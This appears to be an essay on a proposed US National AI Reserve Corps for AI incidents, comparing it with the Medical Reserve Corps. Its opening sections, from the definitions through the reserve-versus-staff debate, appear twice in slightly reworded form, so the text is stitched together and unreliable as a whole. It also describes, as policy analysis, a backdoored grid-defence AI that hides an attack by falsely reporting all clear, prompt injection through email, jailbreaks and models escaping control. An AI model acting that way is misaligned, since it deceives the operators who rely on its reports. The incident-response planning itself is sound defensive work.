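# Reserve corps of technical specialists for surge response to AI incidents

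## What an AI reserve corps would be for

A reserve corps is a standing list of people with other jobs who have agreed in advance to serve a government when it calls. Governments already keep such lists of medical volunteers and cybersecurity workers. A reserve corps for AI incidents would list specialists in machine learning and security. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's failure, theft, misuse or compromise causes or threatens serious harm, such as the theft of a powerful model or false alarms from a military warning system. Between emergencies, the reservists would keep their ordinary jobs while the government checked their backgrounds, arranged security clearances (permission to see classified information) and ran exercises with them. In an emergency, a formal decision called activation would bring them into service within days. The United States ordered the creation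 of such a reserve in June 2026.

In November 2025, *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, made a detailed case for a National AI Reserve Corps in the United States. The paper was written jointly for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Cambridge ERA research programme and the Institute for Law & AI. Surge capacity means extra staff whom an organisation can add quickly for a short time. The paper warns that an AI emergency may require outside experts within days or weeks, while federal hiring usually takes months.

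Unlike a permanent official, a reservist works most of the year for another employer, who pays their salary and keeps their skills in use. Contractors work for a firm that sells the government a service, and US rules bar them from directing federal employees or exercising discretion on the government's behalf. A reservist would serve as a temporary federal employee, inside the chain of command. Contractors are more like reservists when an agency signs a standing contract before an emergency to keep security-cleared experts on retainer, though O'Brien and colleagues think joint drills are harder to arrange that way.

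Some volunteers who turn up unasked may be excellent, but an agency handling a stolen model or a classified system cannot let them work on it until it has checked who they are, whether they can do what they claim and whom else they work for.

### The work and the skills

The Institute for Law & AI report gives the specialists four tasks once an incident has begun: finding the cause, judging what the AI system can do, containing it and repairing it.

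The corps would first need to find the cause of an incident, because the symptoms rarely identify it. If a threat-monitoring system raises its alert level for no visible reason, an enemy may be feeding it false inputs, someone may have broken into it, its behaviour may have drifted as it learned from new data, or its training may have given it aims that its makers never intended. Each would need a different remedy. Judging what a system can do matters most when it has escaped control or reached people who might misuse it. If someone steals a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), officials need to know how much the model would help an attacker before they decide how drastic their response should be. To contain a system, the corps might cut off its access to computing power or track down its copies. Repair would include fixing the fault and adding safeguards against a repeat.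 Throughout, the AI specialists would work in larger teams with biologists, police or power engineers, depending on the emergency.

To help agencies decide whom to recruit, O’Brien and colleagues sort the specialists into eight categories. The examples in the table are simple illustrations.

| Category | What the specialists do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Develop ways to understand, control and secure AI systems | A researcher traces which internal features of a model lie behind a strange decision |
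| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test what a model can do and attack it on purpose to find weaknesses | An evaluator measures whether a stolen model gives real help with biological weapons |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Study what happens when several AI systems deal with one another | An analyst finds two purchasing agents driving each other's prices up and breaks the loop |
| Engineering and hardware implementation and monitoring | Watch running systems, roll them back or shut them down | An engineer returns a hospital's scheduling model to last week's version |
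| Adversarial defence | Protect models under attack and remove planted faults | A specialist retrains a model to remove a behaviour that a saboteur hid in it |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Protect the products built on a model from manipulation | A security engineer stops an office assistant from obeying instructions hidden in an incoming email |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated data and establish where it came from | An investigator finds the batch of false records that skewed a fraud detector |
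| Systems safety and risk governance | Check a model's security controls against federal and international standards | An assessor reviews a repaired model before it returns to service |

An appendix to the report adds security engineering, which covers the safe storage of weights, access control and the protection of data centres.

Demand for these skills would be uneven. The report describes seven possible crises and lists the skills each would require. Model evaluation appears on all seven lists and foundational research on six. Application-layer security appears on none, even though one crisis begins with a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into bypassing its safeguards. Seven hypothetical cases are weak evidence, but an organiser with money for only a few dozen reservists would do well to recruit model evaluators first.

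### A suspect AI system on the power grid

The Institute for Law & AI report describes one of the seven crises in more detail. A group of regional transmission organisations, the non-profits that run the US electricity grid across whole regions, uses an AI system to detect and defend against cyberattacks. The system did well in tests and in its first months. Then operators notice small, unexplained swings in power flow that become more frequent, while the system keeps reporting that all is clear. It has also stopped flagging a kind of intrusion attempt it used to catch regularly. A week earlier, a hostile state with a history of building cyberweapons invaded an American ally.

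The grid's security team suspects a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant in a model until a particular signal triggers it. The team looks for malware or an active break-in and finds neither.

Switching the system off would be a bad response because each grid operator would fall back on its own older tools. The group would lose its automated detection and its coordination between regions just when an attack looks most likely. Leaving the system on, however, may help the attackers and hide what they are doing. The winter storm of 2021 gives a sense of the stakes, since damage to the energy grid led to more than 200 deaths and tens of billions of dollars in costs.

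The federal government forms a task force. Officials consulted for the report expected it to include the FBI, the Department of Energy, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the emergency agency FEMA, among others. The task force calls in AI specialists, who first look for the cause. They go through the system's logs and try to rule out other explanations, such as an insider. They check its past decisions for signs of manipulation and trace the model's history from training to installation to find where someone could have tampered with it. This history and their examination of the model's internal workings point strongly to a backdoor that the invading state triggered on purpose.

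The specialists then have to work out how far the damage goes. Some use interpretability methods, which examine the model's internal workings, to find the mechanism. Others test the model with hostile inputs to learn what triggers the behaviour. At the same time, others develop detection signatures, which are patterns that let investigators check quickly whether other critical infrastructure has the same fault.

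None of this guarantees that the specialists have found everything. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, cautioned that interpretability tools could not yet reliably explain why a model had produced a given output. O'Brien and colleagues allow for this weakness by having their hypothetical team plan as if part of the backdoor might survive. The team designs procedures that let human operators overrule the system, and a way to shut it down safely. For a lasting repair, the specialists work with the grid operators and the system's developers to plan a complete replacement while the power stays on.

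The scenario requires six of the eight skill categories, all except application-layer security and risk governance. Most people with these skills work outside government. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, and their teams often cover the whole range of these skills. University departments are strong in interpretability and in attacks on machine learning. Small non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR specialise in controlling and evaluating models. MITRE and RAND, which run federally funded research centres, could probably send people soonest because more of their staff already hold clearances, but they could not supply enough people. Many researchers at frontier companies are foreign nationals and cannot get a clearance.

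The government had few such specialists when the report came out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the main federal team for testing AI models, had slightly over 20 staff, who worked on backdoors and many other problems. The intelligence community's research agency was finishing a programme on hidden faults of this kind. The national laboratories also have AI security experts, as does the National Security Agency, though outsiders cannot tell how many it employs. The cyber agencies have many cybersecurity experts but few who also know AI, and the grid case requires expertise in both. The developer knows the system best, but relying on it is awkward because investigators must also examine its training process for signs of sabotage.

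### A reserve or permanent staff

O'Brien and colleagues argue for a reserve over hiring permanent specialists on grounds of cost, pay limits, up-to-date skills and flexibility. Keeping hundreds of specialists on salaries that match the private sector's would be prohibitively expensive, they argue, and the law would probably not allow it. The best-paid researchers at frontier companies earn seven or even eight figures a year, while federal pay stops at six. Reservists also keep working on the newest systems at their employers' expense, whereas an official who left a frontier company some years ago may know mainly the systems of that time. The government could also change the reserve's membership more easily than its permanent staff, which is useful because nobody can predict which emergency will come.

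The pay argument is hard to answer for a staff of hundreds but much weaker for a staff of forty. The flexibility argument is also weaker than it looks, because evaluators appear in all seven of the paper's own scenarios, so a permanent team of them would have work whichever one came true. The argument about current skills seems to me the hardest to answer, because no salary would solve that problem.

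## What an AI reserve corps would be for

A reserve corps is a standing list of people with other jobs who have agreed in advance to serve a government when it calls. Governments already keep such lists of medical volunteers and cybersecurity workers, and a reserve corps for AI incidents would list specialists in machine learning and security. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's failure, theft, misuse or compromise causes or threatens serious harm, such as the theft of a powerful model or a military warning system that starts raising false alarms. Between emergencies, the government would check the reservists' backgrounds, arrange security clearances (permission to see classified information) and run exercises with them. In an emergency, a formal decision called activation would bring them into service within days. The United States ordered the creation of such a reserve in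 June 2026.

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 paper by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, makes a detailed case for a National AI Reserve Corps in the United States. Surge capacity means extra staff whom an organisation can add quickly for a short time. The authors, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the Cambridge ERA research programme and the Institute for Law & AI, worry that an AI emergency may call for outside experts within days or weeks, while federal hiring usually takes months.

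A reservist, unlike a permanent official, works most of the year for another employer, which pays their salary and keeps their skills in use. A contractor works for a firm that sells the government a service, and US procurement rules bar contractors from directing federal employees or exercising discretion on the government's behalf. A reservist would serve as a temporary federal employee, inside the chain of command. The distinction between reservists and contractors is less clear when an agency signs a standing contract before an emergency to keep cleared experts on retainer, though O'Brien and colleagues think joint drills are harder to arrange that way.

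Nobody has checked who unsolicited volunteers are, whether they can do what they claim, or whom else they work for. Some may be excellent, but an agency handling a stolen model or a classified system cannot give them access until it has made those checks.

### The work and the skills

The Institute for Law & AI report gives the specialists four tasks once an incident has begun. They find the cause, judge what the AI system can do, contain it and repair it.

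Finding the cause comes first because the symptoms rarely reveal it. If a threat-monitoring system raises its alert level for no visible reason, an enemy may be feeding it false inputs, someone may have broken into it, its behaviour may have drifted as it learned from new data, or its training may have given it aims that its makers never intended. Each would need a different remedy. Judging what a system can do matters most when it has escaped control or been obtained by people who might misuse it. If someone steals a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, officials need to know how much the model would help an attacker before they decide how drastic the response should be. Containment might mean cutting off a system's access to computing power or tracking down its copies. Repair includes fixing the fault and adding safeguards against a repeat. On all these tasks, the AI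 specialists would work in larger teams with biologists, police or power engineers, depending on the emergency.

To help agencies decide whom to recruit, O’Brien and colleagues sort the specialists into eight categories. The examples in the table are simple illustrations.

| Category | What the specialists do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Develop ways to understand, control and secure AI systems | A researcher traces which internal features of a model lie behind a strange decision |
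| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Test what a model can do and attack it on purpose to find weaknesses | An evaluator measures whether a stolen model gives real help with biological weapons |
| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Study what happens when several AI systems deal with one another | An analyst finds two purchasing agents driving each other's prices up and breaks the loop |
| Engineering and hardware implementation and monitoring | Watch running systems, roll them back or shut them down | An engineer returns a hospital's scheduling model to last week's version |
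| Adversarial defence | Protect models under attack and remove planted faults | A specialist retrains a model to remove a behaviour that a saboteur hid in it |
| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Protect products that run on a model from manipulation | A security engineer stops an office assistant from obeying instructions hidden in an incoming email |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated data and establish where it came from | An investigator finds the batch of false records that skewed a fraud detector |
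| Systems safety and risk governance | Check a model's security controls against federal and international standards | An assessor reviews a repaired model before it returns to service |

An appendix adds a ninth category, security engineering, which covers the safe storage of weights, access control and the protection of data centres.

Demand for these skills would be uneven. The report lists the skills needed in each of seven hypothetical crises. Model evaluation appears on all seven lists and foundational research on six. Application-layer security appears on none, though one crisis begins with a jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into bypassing its safeguards. Seven hypothetical cases are weak evidence, but if an organiser could afford only a few dozen reservists, it would make sense to recruit model evaluators first.

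### A suspect AI system on the power grid

The Institute for Law & AI report describes one of the seven crises in more detail. A group of regional transmission organisations, the non-profits that run the US electricity grid across whole regions, uses an AI system to detect and defend against cyberattacks. The system did well in tests and early use. Then operators notice small, unexplained swings in the flow of power, more and more often, while the system keeps reporting that all is clear. It has also stopped flagging a kind of intrusion attempt it used to catch regularly. A week earlier, a hostile state with a history of building cyberweapons invaded an American ally.

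The grid's security team suspects a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that lies dormant in a model until a particular signal triggers it. The team looks for malware or an active break-in and finds neither.

Switching the system off would be a bad response because each grid operator would fall back on its own older tools. The group would lose its automated detection and its coordination between regions just when an attack looks most likely. Leaving the system on, however, may help the attackers and hide what they are doing. To illustrate the stakes, the paper cites the winter storm of 2021, when damage to the energy grid led to more than 200 deaths and tens of billions of dollars in costs.

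The federal government forms a task force, which would probably include the FBI, the Department of Energy, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the emergency agency FEMA. The task force calls in AI specialists, who first look for the cause. They go through the system's logs and try to rule out other explanations, such as an insider. They check its past decisions for signs of manipulation and trace the model's history from training to installation to find where someone could have tampered with it. That history and their examination of the model's internals point strongly to a backdoor that the invading state triggered on purpose.

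The specialists then have to work out how far the damage goes. Some use interpretability methods to look inside the model for the mechanism behind the behaviour. Others test the model with hostile inputs to learn what triggers it. At the same time, specialists develop detection signatures, patterns that let investigators quickly check whether other critical infrastructure has the same fault.

The specialists may still have missed something. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, cautioned that interpretability tools could not yet reliably explain why a model had produced a given output. O'Brien and colleagues allow for the same weakness, so the team in their scenario plans for the possibility that part of the backdoor might survive. It designs procedures for human operators to overrule the system and a way to shut it down safely.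 The lasting fix is to replace the system completely, which the specialists plan with the grid operators and the system's developers while the power stays on.

The scenario requires six of the eight categories, all but application-layer security and risk governance. Most people with these skills work outside government. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security, and their teams often have all of these skills. University departments are strong in interpretability and in attacks on machine learning. Small non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR specialise in controlling and evaluating models. Federally funded research centres such as MITRE and RAND could probably send people soonest, because more of their staff already hold clearances, but they could not supply enough people. Many researchers at frontier companies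 are foreign nationals and cannot get a clearance.

The government had few of these specialists when the report came out. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which one interviewee called the leading federal group for assessing AI, had slightly over 20 staff, who worked on backdoors and many other things. The intelligence community's research agency was finishing a programme on hidden faults of this kind. The national laboratories and the National Security Agency (NSA) also have AI security experts, though outsiders cannot tell how many the NSA employs. The cyber agencies have many cybersecurity experts but few who also know AI, and the grid case needs both skills. The developer probably knows the system best, but relying on it is awkward because investigators have to examine its training process for signs of sabotage.

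### A reserve or permanent staff

O'Brien and colleagues argue for a reserve rather than permanent government hires on grounds of cost, pay ceilings, up-to-date skills and flexibility. Keeping hundreds of specialists on salaries that match the private sector's would cost too much, and existing pay rules would probably forbid it. The best-paid researchers at frontier companies earn seven or even eight figures a year, while federal salaries stop at six. Reservists would also keep working on the newest systems at their employers' expense, whereas an official who left a frontier company some years ago may know mainly the systems of that time. And because nobody can predict which emergency will come, it helps that a reserve's membership is easier to change than a permanent staff.

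The pay argument is hard to answer for a staff of hundreds but much weaker for a staff of forty. The flexibility argument is also weaker than it looks, because all seven of the paper's scenarios include evaluators, so a permanent team of them would have work whichever scenario came true. The argument about current skills is the hardest to answer, because a higher salary does not solve that problem.

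The Department of Homeland Security recruited about 50 people to an "AI Corps" in 2024, which shows the government can find technical staff when it tries. But according to the Institute for Law & AI report, a number of them had since resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer of paid departure. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the federal personnel office told agencies to put technology recruiting at the centre of their staffing plans. The office also set a goal that at least 33% of outside hires be early-career workers. That may bring in more people, but few early-career workers have run a frontier model's defences.

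A reserve is of little use without permanent staff who know enough to direct it. They have to recognise the incident, decide whom to call, tell the reservists what to do and judge their work. Under federal guidance, an agency that gives contractors critical work must keep employees with the expertise to evaluate the results and "formulate alternatives", and an official must give final approval where necessary. The reason for this rule also applies to reservists. An official who cannot follow a specialist's reasoning will tend to accept whatever the specialist recommends, and the specialist's employer may have a stake in the decision.

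Some of this work is also poorly suited to short stints. Interviewees told O'Brien and colleagues that people on temporary postings struggle in management and leadership roles, which established staff may need training to fill. They also stressed the value of people who know both AI and a second field, such as biology, and can translate between the experts in each, because building a shared technical language takes longer than most crises last. Reservists who arrive on the third day also cannot handle the first report of an incident, which Ortega proposes that AI companies make to a government agency within 24 hours. Under this proposal, the agency would coordinate containment and later investigate the cause.

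O'Brien and colleagues do not dispute any of this; they want better hiring as well as a reserve. Other proposals also pair the two. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, Mahmood (2026) asks Congress to create a part-time Tech Force Reserve, fund the U.S. Tech Force (a federal recruiting programme for technologists), and set up a new authority for hiring AI experts. In *America's military is racing to integrate AI*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) calls for a reserve of experts with security clearances alongside a permanent AI career track for the armed forces. The remaining disagreement is over the size of the permanent core. The seven scenarios suggest that a few dozen evaluators and technically literate managers would be a sensible minimum, with the rarer skills held in reserve.

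### How AI emergency planning began

Planning for AI emergencies is a little older than the proposal for a reserve. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) draws on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where officials prepare for threats whose form and timing they cannot know. Its scenarios are an AI system escaping human control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, the paper examines how the federal government would detect the threat and how it could respond.

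Their ten recommendations included regular interviews with staff at AI companies, a hotline, inspectors stationed inside the companies, written plans and regular drills. They also wanted a preparedness unit to forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. These are mostly jobs for permanent officials, and the ten do not include a pool of outside specialists. O'Brien and colleagues, who cite the paper, considered where the extra people would come from. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have a federal department write plans for AI crises, including how it would work with AI developers, and look for gaps in its own staffing.

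*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how China added AI to its existing disaster-response system. In February 2025 a new National Emergency Response Plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later President Xi Jinping called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response at a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body. In September 2025 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines follow the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. They also sort incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, which depend partly on business losses and the importance of the affected services and data, according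 to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

An early and fairly mild test came at the start of 2026, when Chinese companies and local governments rushed to adopt OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. The national cyber-emergency team warned that the agent might misread instructions and delete emails or production data, and regulators restricted its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that the new plan repeated the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response in wording close to Xi's. In September, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still urging the country to quickly create a comprehensive system to control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

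Zhang and colleagues consider China's measures better suited to harmful content and ordinary security breaches than to catastrophe. They also suggest something close to a reserve, in which a company in an emergency might call on pre-vetted experts from government or independent organisations to help patch its models. In the American proposal, the specialists mostly go from companies to the government.

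## The US Medical Reserve Corps

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, doctors and nurses travelled to the sites on their own initiative, and the people running the response had little way of knowing which of them were qualified. Rob Tosatto, who ran the Medical Reserve Corps nationally from 2003 to 2017, and a co-author later called the result "frustrating for everyone", according to Undark's *With Mass Vaccination, Medical Volunteers Face a New Test* (2021). Malaysian officials had similar trouble in 2020. *Workforce Mobilization From the National Institutes of Health* reports that so many people offered to help with COVID-19 that screening them took a great deal of time, and that the lack of a medical volunteer registry slowed the first deployments.

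After the 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush asked the Surgeon General, Richard Carmona, to find a way to organise medical volunteers. Carmona's office chose independent local units, which would also help with routine public health work between emergencies. Some overworked local officials did not want to coordinate them. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the federal health department's emergency branch, oversees the corps. According to ASPR's *Training, Preparing, Responding* (2026), the pilot began in 2002 with 42 units, and Congress wrote the corps into law in 2006. By then, thousands of volunteers had already worked in shelters and clinics after Hurricane Katrina.

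### Units, sponsors and activation

Every unit has a sponsor, usually the local health department. The National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) helps to administer the corps. Its *2022 Network Profile* (2022), a survey of 541 units, found that 71% were affiliated with a local health department and 8% with a state one. Universities and charities sponsor others. The University of Minnesota's unit has 1,800 active volunteers, grouped by expertise into "strike teams" led by practising faculty.

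A unit leader recruits volunteers, trains them and matches them to jobs. Most leaders hold paid posts, but about half spend nine hours a week or less on the corps. State coordinators and ten federal regional liaisons support the leaders. The national office, which is part of ASPR, provides guidance, training and small grants but does not command the units. ASPR told Undark that the units "are not federal assets".

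Activation is mostly local too. For *Public Health Preparedness* (2025), the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, interviewed unit leaders in six states and Puerto Rico. In four of these places the units decided whether to deploy, though the state sometimes asked them to. In two, the state health department directed deployments. Federal law also lets willing members deploy to areas in need during a public health emergency. Kavita Patel, a doctor who had seen volunteers deployed that way after Katrina, hoped for a federal deployment during the Covid-19 vaccination campaign, but in January 2021 the federal health department said it had no such plan.

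Units recruit mainly by word of mouth. NACCHO has written core competencies for volunteers, but units decide how closely to follow them, and only 70% had a written training plan in 2022. Fewer than half required the introductory course on the Incident Command System, the management structure that US emergency services share. ASPR paid for a deployment guide with templates called mission sets, each of which describes one job, such as reinforcing a hospital, and lists who can do it, whether they need a licence and what they should practise each year. About a fifth of units had used them. An organiser of an AI reserve could write similar templates for examining a stolen model or tracing a backdoor.

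### How a state checks a volunteer

Credential verification means checking in advance that a volunteer has the qualifications and licences they claim. In 2002 Congress created the Emergency System for Advance Registration of Volunteer Health Professionals (ESAR-VHP) for this purpose. It is a collection of separate state registries that follow common federal guidelines.

A nurse who wants to volunteer enters her contact details and occupation, along with her licence number, the name on the licence and its expiry date. The state verifies her identity, licence and any hospital privileges (permission to treat a hospital's patients). It then places her in one of the four levels set out in GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2020). The examples in the table are illustrative.

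| Level | Who belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People who are clinically active in a hospital, as employees or with hospital privileges | A nurse on a surgical ward |
| 2 | People who are clinically active elsewhere | A nurse in a care home |
| 3 | People who meet the basic qualifications to practise in the state | A licensed nurse who now works for an insurer |
| 4 | People with useful health experience or education who can assist clinicians without a licence | A medical student, or a retired doctor whose licence has lapsed |

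The registry then passes the volunteer to a local organiser. In New York, the state validates her licence and forwards her application to the county, which emails her a link for booking shifts, according to the state nurses' association (NYSNA). New York City's unit adds an online orientation and a short training session when the shift starts. In 2022, 83% of units ran background checks on at least some volunteers, up from 66% in 2020, and those that did not mostly cited the cost. Under the national guide, unit leaders verify medical credentials again before a deployment.

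*Augmenting the Disaster Healthcare Workforce* (Iserson, 2020) explains that a volunteer with a valid state licence also needs the hospital's approval for the procedures they may perform there. In a disaster, the hospital can decide quickly. A doctor presents a licence, photo identification and usually proof of malpractice insurance. The chief executive then normally grants temporary privileges on the recommendation of the head of the medical staff. The hospital can check the doctor's training, specialties and any disciplinary action in a database covering more than a million doctors and physician assistants.

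Almost all units (97%) verify medical credentials. In states whose registries cannot look up licences automatically, unit leaders told GAO that processing applications was a burden. State registries use the same definitions but cannot exchange data with each other.

Each registry has to record every emergency organisation a volunteer belongs to, because a nurse may be listed with both her local unit and a federal medical team. Planners may still double-count her by treating her as available to the reserve when her own hospital will need her in the same emergency. The risk is greatest for level 1 volunteers, who have the strongest credentials, because hospitals already rely on them.

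### Lawsuits, injuries and state borders

A volunteer who harms a patient may face a lawsuit. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields people who volunteer for governments and non-profits from liability for ordinary negligence, but not gross negligence, if they hold any licence the work requires. State protections vary widely. In NACCHO's survey, 41% of units had further protection from state law or agency rules, while 30% had nothing beyond the federal minimum or did not know what they had. Fewer than half of units reported malpractice or other liability cover even for declared emergencies.

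Compensation for injuries is a separate problem, because workers' compensation is designed for employees. An unpaid vaccinator who catches a disease at work may have no claim unless state law extends the scheme to volunteers. Still, only 11% of unit leaders named the lack of workers' compensation as an obstacle to recruitment, and 12% named the lack of liability cover, while 58% named their own shortage of time. The survey did not include people who had decided against volunteering, so it may understate how much the legal gaps deter them.

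A volunteer's licence may not be valid in another state. Every state has joined the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, under which a state that asks for help recognises the licences of the people another state sends. The compact also deals with liability, injury compensation and the repayment of costs. But it covers state personnel, and its licence recognition does not extend to private-sector volunteers unless a state takes separate action. GAO reported in 2020 that, as of April, 12 states and the District of Columbia still lacked sufficient authority to send volunteers to other states.

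A model law, the Uniform Emergency Volunteer Health Practitioners Act, recognises out-of-state licences during a declared emergency, but only 18 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it by 2020. Other states made ad hoc arrangements, and 44 states had taken some action on licensing for the pandemic by mid-April. New York's governor offered provisional licences to clinicians from other states, and the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) reported that this helped hospitals bring in visiting doctors quickly.

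### The National Disaster Medical System

The federal government also has its own medical reserve, the National Disaster Medical System. Its members have ordinary jobs but become paid, temporary federal employees when the government activates them. The government covers them for malpractice claims and work injuries, and they may practise in any state it sends them to, so they avoid most of the legal problems that local volunteers face.

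Congress also gave them the job protection that military reservists have under the Uniformed Services Employment and Reemployment Rights Act. Their employers must release them and later take them back, normally into the position they would have held if they had never left. Unpaid Medical Reserve Corps volunteers have no comparable general right under federal law, so those with full-time jobs must negotiate leave or serve in the evenings and at weekends. Unit leaders told GAO that conflicts with work were one reason they lost volunteers after the pandemic.

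Federal teams have often practised together and bring much of what they need, but they can be slow. Iserson blames bureaucracy for delays that in some cases left a state waiting at least ten days for a working team. Local volunteers can be much quicker. More than 30 deployed at short notice after the shooting at Brown University, where they helped set up a centre to reunite families.

The AI reservists that O'Brien and colleagues propose would be temporary federal employees, like the staff of the National Disaster Medical System, so that system is a closer model for their pay and legal status than the Medical Reserve Corps. Delays like that system's would be a serious problem for a corps meant to arrive within days.

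### Enrolment and service during COVID-19

In September 2019, units in 48 states and the District of Columbia reported 102,767 health workers, of whom 43% were nurses and 10% physicians. They also reported some 75,000 volunteers without medical training. ASPR's *Medical Reserve Corps COVID-19 Report* (2022) puts total enrolment at about 179,000 in early 2020 and over 300,000 in 2022. NACCHO credits the volunteers with more than 3.8 million hours of pandemic work. They answered phones, traced contacts, collected samples and staffed vaccination clinics. Unit leaders in four of the places GAO studied said that some of the work, such as mass vaccination, would have been impossible without the volunteers.

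Far fewer people served than enrolled, but the official figures make it hard to tell how many. ASPR reports that 80% of units provided volunteers, but a unit counts whether it sent four people or four hundred. Deployment totals can also include the same person several times, and one volunteer worked at 70 vaccination clinics.

The Oregon Health Authority published a more useful figure, counting nearly 1,000 people from its state registry who served in 2021 and 2022 and gave more than 65,000 hours, or roughly 65 hours each. The registry had nearly 5,000 members in April 2026, according to its bulletin, SERV-OR (2026). If it was about the same size during the pandemic, one member in five served. At 65 hours each, the national total of 3.8 million hours would have taken about 58,000 people. One state is a weak basis for a national estimate, but 58,000 is probably closer to the number who served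 than 300,000 is.

States differed in how well they used their volunteers. Virginia began training vaccinators in February 2020, and its governor appealed publicly for recruits that April. By June 2021 its volunteers had given more than 630,000 hours, according to Serve Virginia, or about 45 for every person enrolled.

In New York City, by contrast, some volunteers sat idle while hospitals were overwhelmed. A former first responder who had registered on 18 March 2020 told The Independent that he had received only automated replies. The city had a similar problem during Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The NYC Health Department estimated that a better scheduling system might have put as many as 3,000 more volunteers to work then. When Carmona telephoned communities during the pandemic, he found that some leaders did not know what the corps was.

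Large volunteer lists also shrink quickly once someone checks them. California set up a separate, paid Health Corps in 2020, and 95,000 people expressed interest. According to the Long Beach Post, about a third had valid licences, roughly 4,600 qualified and only 850 signed up.

Many of those who served through the Medical Reserve Corps joined after the emergency had begun. The District of Columbia's unit received more than 3,000 registrations within weeks of an appeal by the mayor. Most of the 31 volunteers GAO interviewed had joined in 2020 or 2021. The corps was therefore, to a considerable extent, a way to register and organise newcomers, and some units waived their usual training to get them started.

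Some established members had good reason to stay at home. In 2022 a quarter of volunteers were 66 or older, the age group in most danger from the virus, and 41% of units named exposure to risk as a barrier to their response.

### Numbers and money since the pandemic

The corps now has more than 270,000 volunteers in roughly 700 units, according to ASPR's *About the Office of Medical Reserve Corps (MRC)*, but the volunteer count is unreliable. Units are supposed to update their figures every 90 days, but GAO found that the July 2024 data didn't record when 540 of 748 units' counts were last changed. Between 2020 and 2023, 281 of 678 units reported the same number of volunteers every year, although real membership was changing sharply at the time. One Illinois unit, for example, grew from 200 to about 2,000 and then fell back to about 220.

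Of the 21 unit leaders who answered the auditors' questionnaire, 11 said their published counts were wrong, and 12 said they had not known they were supposed to report quarterly. GAO recommended a better way to keep the counts current and asked ASPR to complete its annual assessments of units. The health department agreed and introduced a new reporting option in February 2025, but GAO's web page on the audit still lists both recommendations as open.

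Volunteers gave almost 300,000 hours in 2025, or only a little over one hour for each person on the list. ASPR values this time at about $11.7 million.

The national programme has a small annual budget, which had fallen from $10 million or $11 million to around $6 million by the time of the pandemic. Congress then provided a one-time $100 million through the American Rescue Plan Act of 2021. Half of it funded grants to 33 states and other jurisdictions, ranging from $376,000 to $2.5 million. Puerto Rico used its grant to double its number of volunteers and to train strike teams with local health and emergency officials.

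ASPR made these grants between 2023 and 2025. Leaders in two of the places GAO studied had already warned that they might not be able to keep staff hired with one-time funds. In May 2026 ASPR was asking Congress to renew the law that authorises the corps. It has also been reviewing its programmes under an executive order on state and local preparedness, according to its notice of a planned online resource hub for units.

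### What carries over to an AI reserve

A state board has assessed every licensed nurse, so an official can check a stranger's licence number to confirm that they meet the same minimum standard of skill as other nurses. Machine learning has no equivalent licence. A degree or job title is a poor substitute, because an engineer who has spent ten years building shopping recommendation systems may never have looked for a backdoor in a model.

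AI specialists have no equivalent of a medical licence, but even in medicine a licence is only the first check. The hospital still decides which procedures a doctor may perform. An AI reserve would have to do nearly all its checking at that second stage, one person at a time. It could examine past work, check references and set practical tests, such as finding a fault planted in a model. Individual checks would be impractical for 100,000 nurses but feasible for a few hundred specialists, provided the government had staff able to mark the tests. One advantage of having no licences is that an AI specialist could work in any state without a licensing board's permission.

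The top level of ESAR-VHP offers another possibility, because it relies on a hospital already trusting the volunteer with its patients. The nearest equivalent would be a frontier company vouching for its own evaluator. The company would know the evaluator's abilities better than any official could, but it might have an interest in who investigates its models, and it might need the evaluator back during the incident.

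Local organisation would carry over less well to an AI reserve. When wildfires struck Maui in 2023, the island's unit had no leader, and units from the other Hawaiian islands sent volunteers to help. Neighbouring units can do this because most disasters leave neighbouring places unharmed. If thieves copied a model's stolen weights to servers in several countries, no county health department would be the obvious one to call out its unit. Even in the power-grid scenario, which has physical sites, the same suspect model serves every region, so one good team could examine it for all of them. The decision to activate the reserve would have to be national. If the reserve had units at all, it would make more sense to organise them by skill, as the University of Minnesota does with its strike teams.

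An AI incident that affects the whole country would be more like a pandemic than a wildfire, because every region would need help at once. During Hurricane Douglas in 2020, Hawaii's units sent volunteers to the storm shelters only after they had staffed the pandemic response. An AI reserve could also run short of people if one flaw affected several companies' models and each company wanted to keep its specialists.

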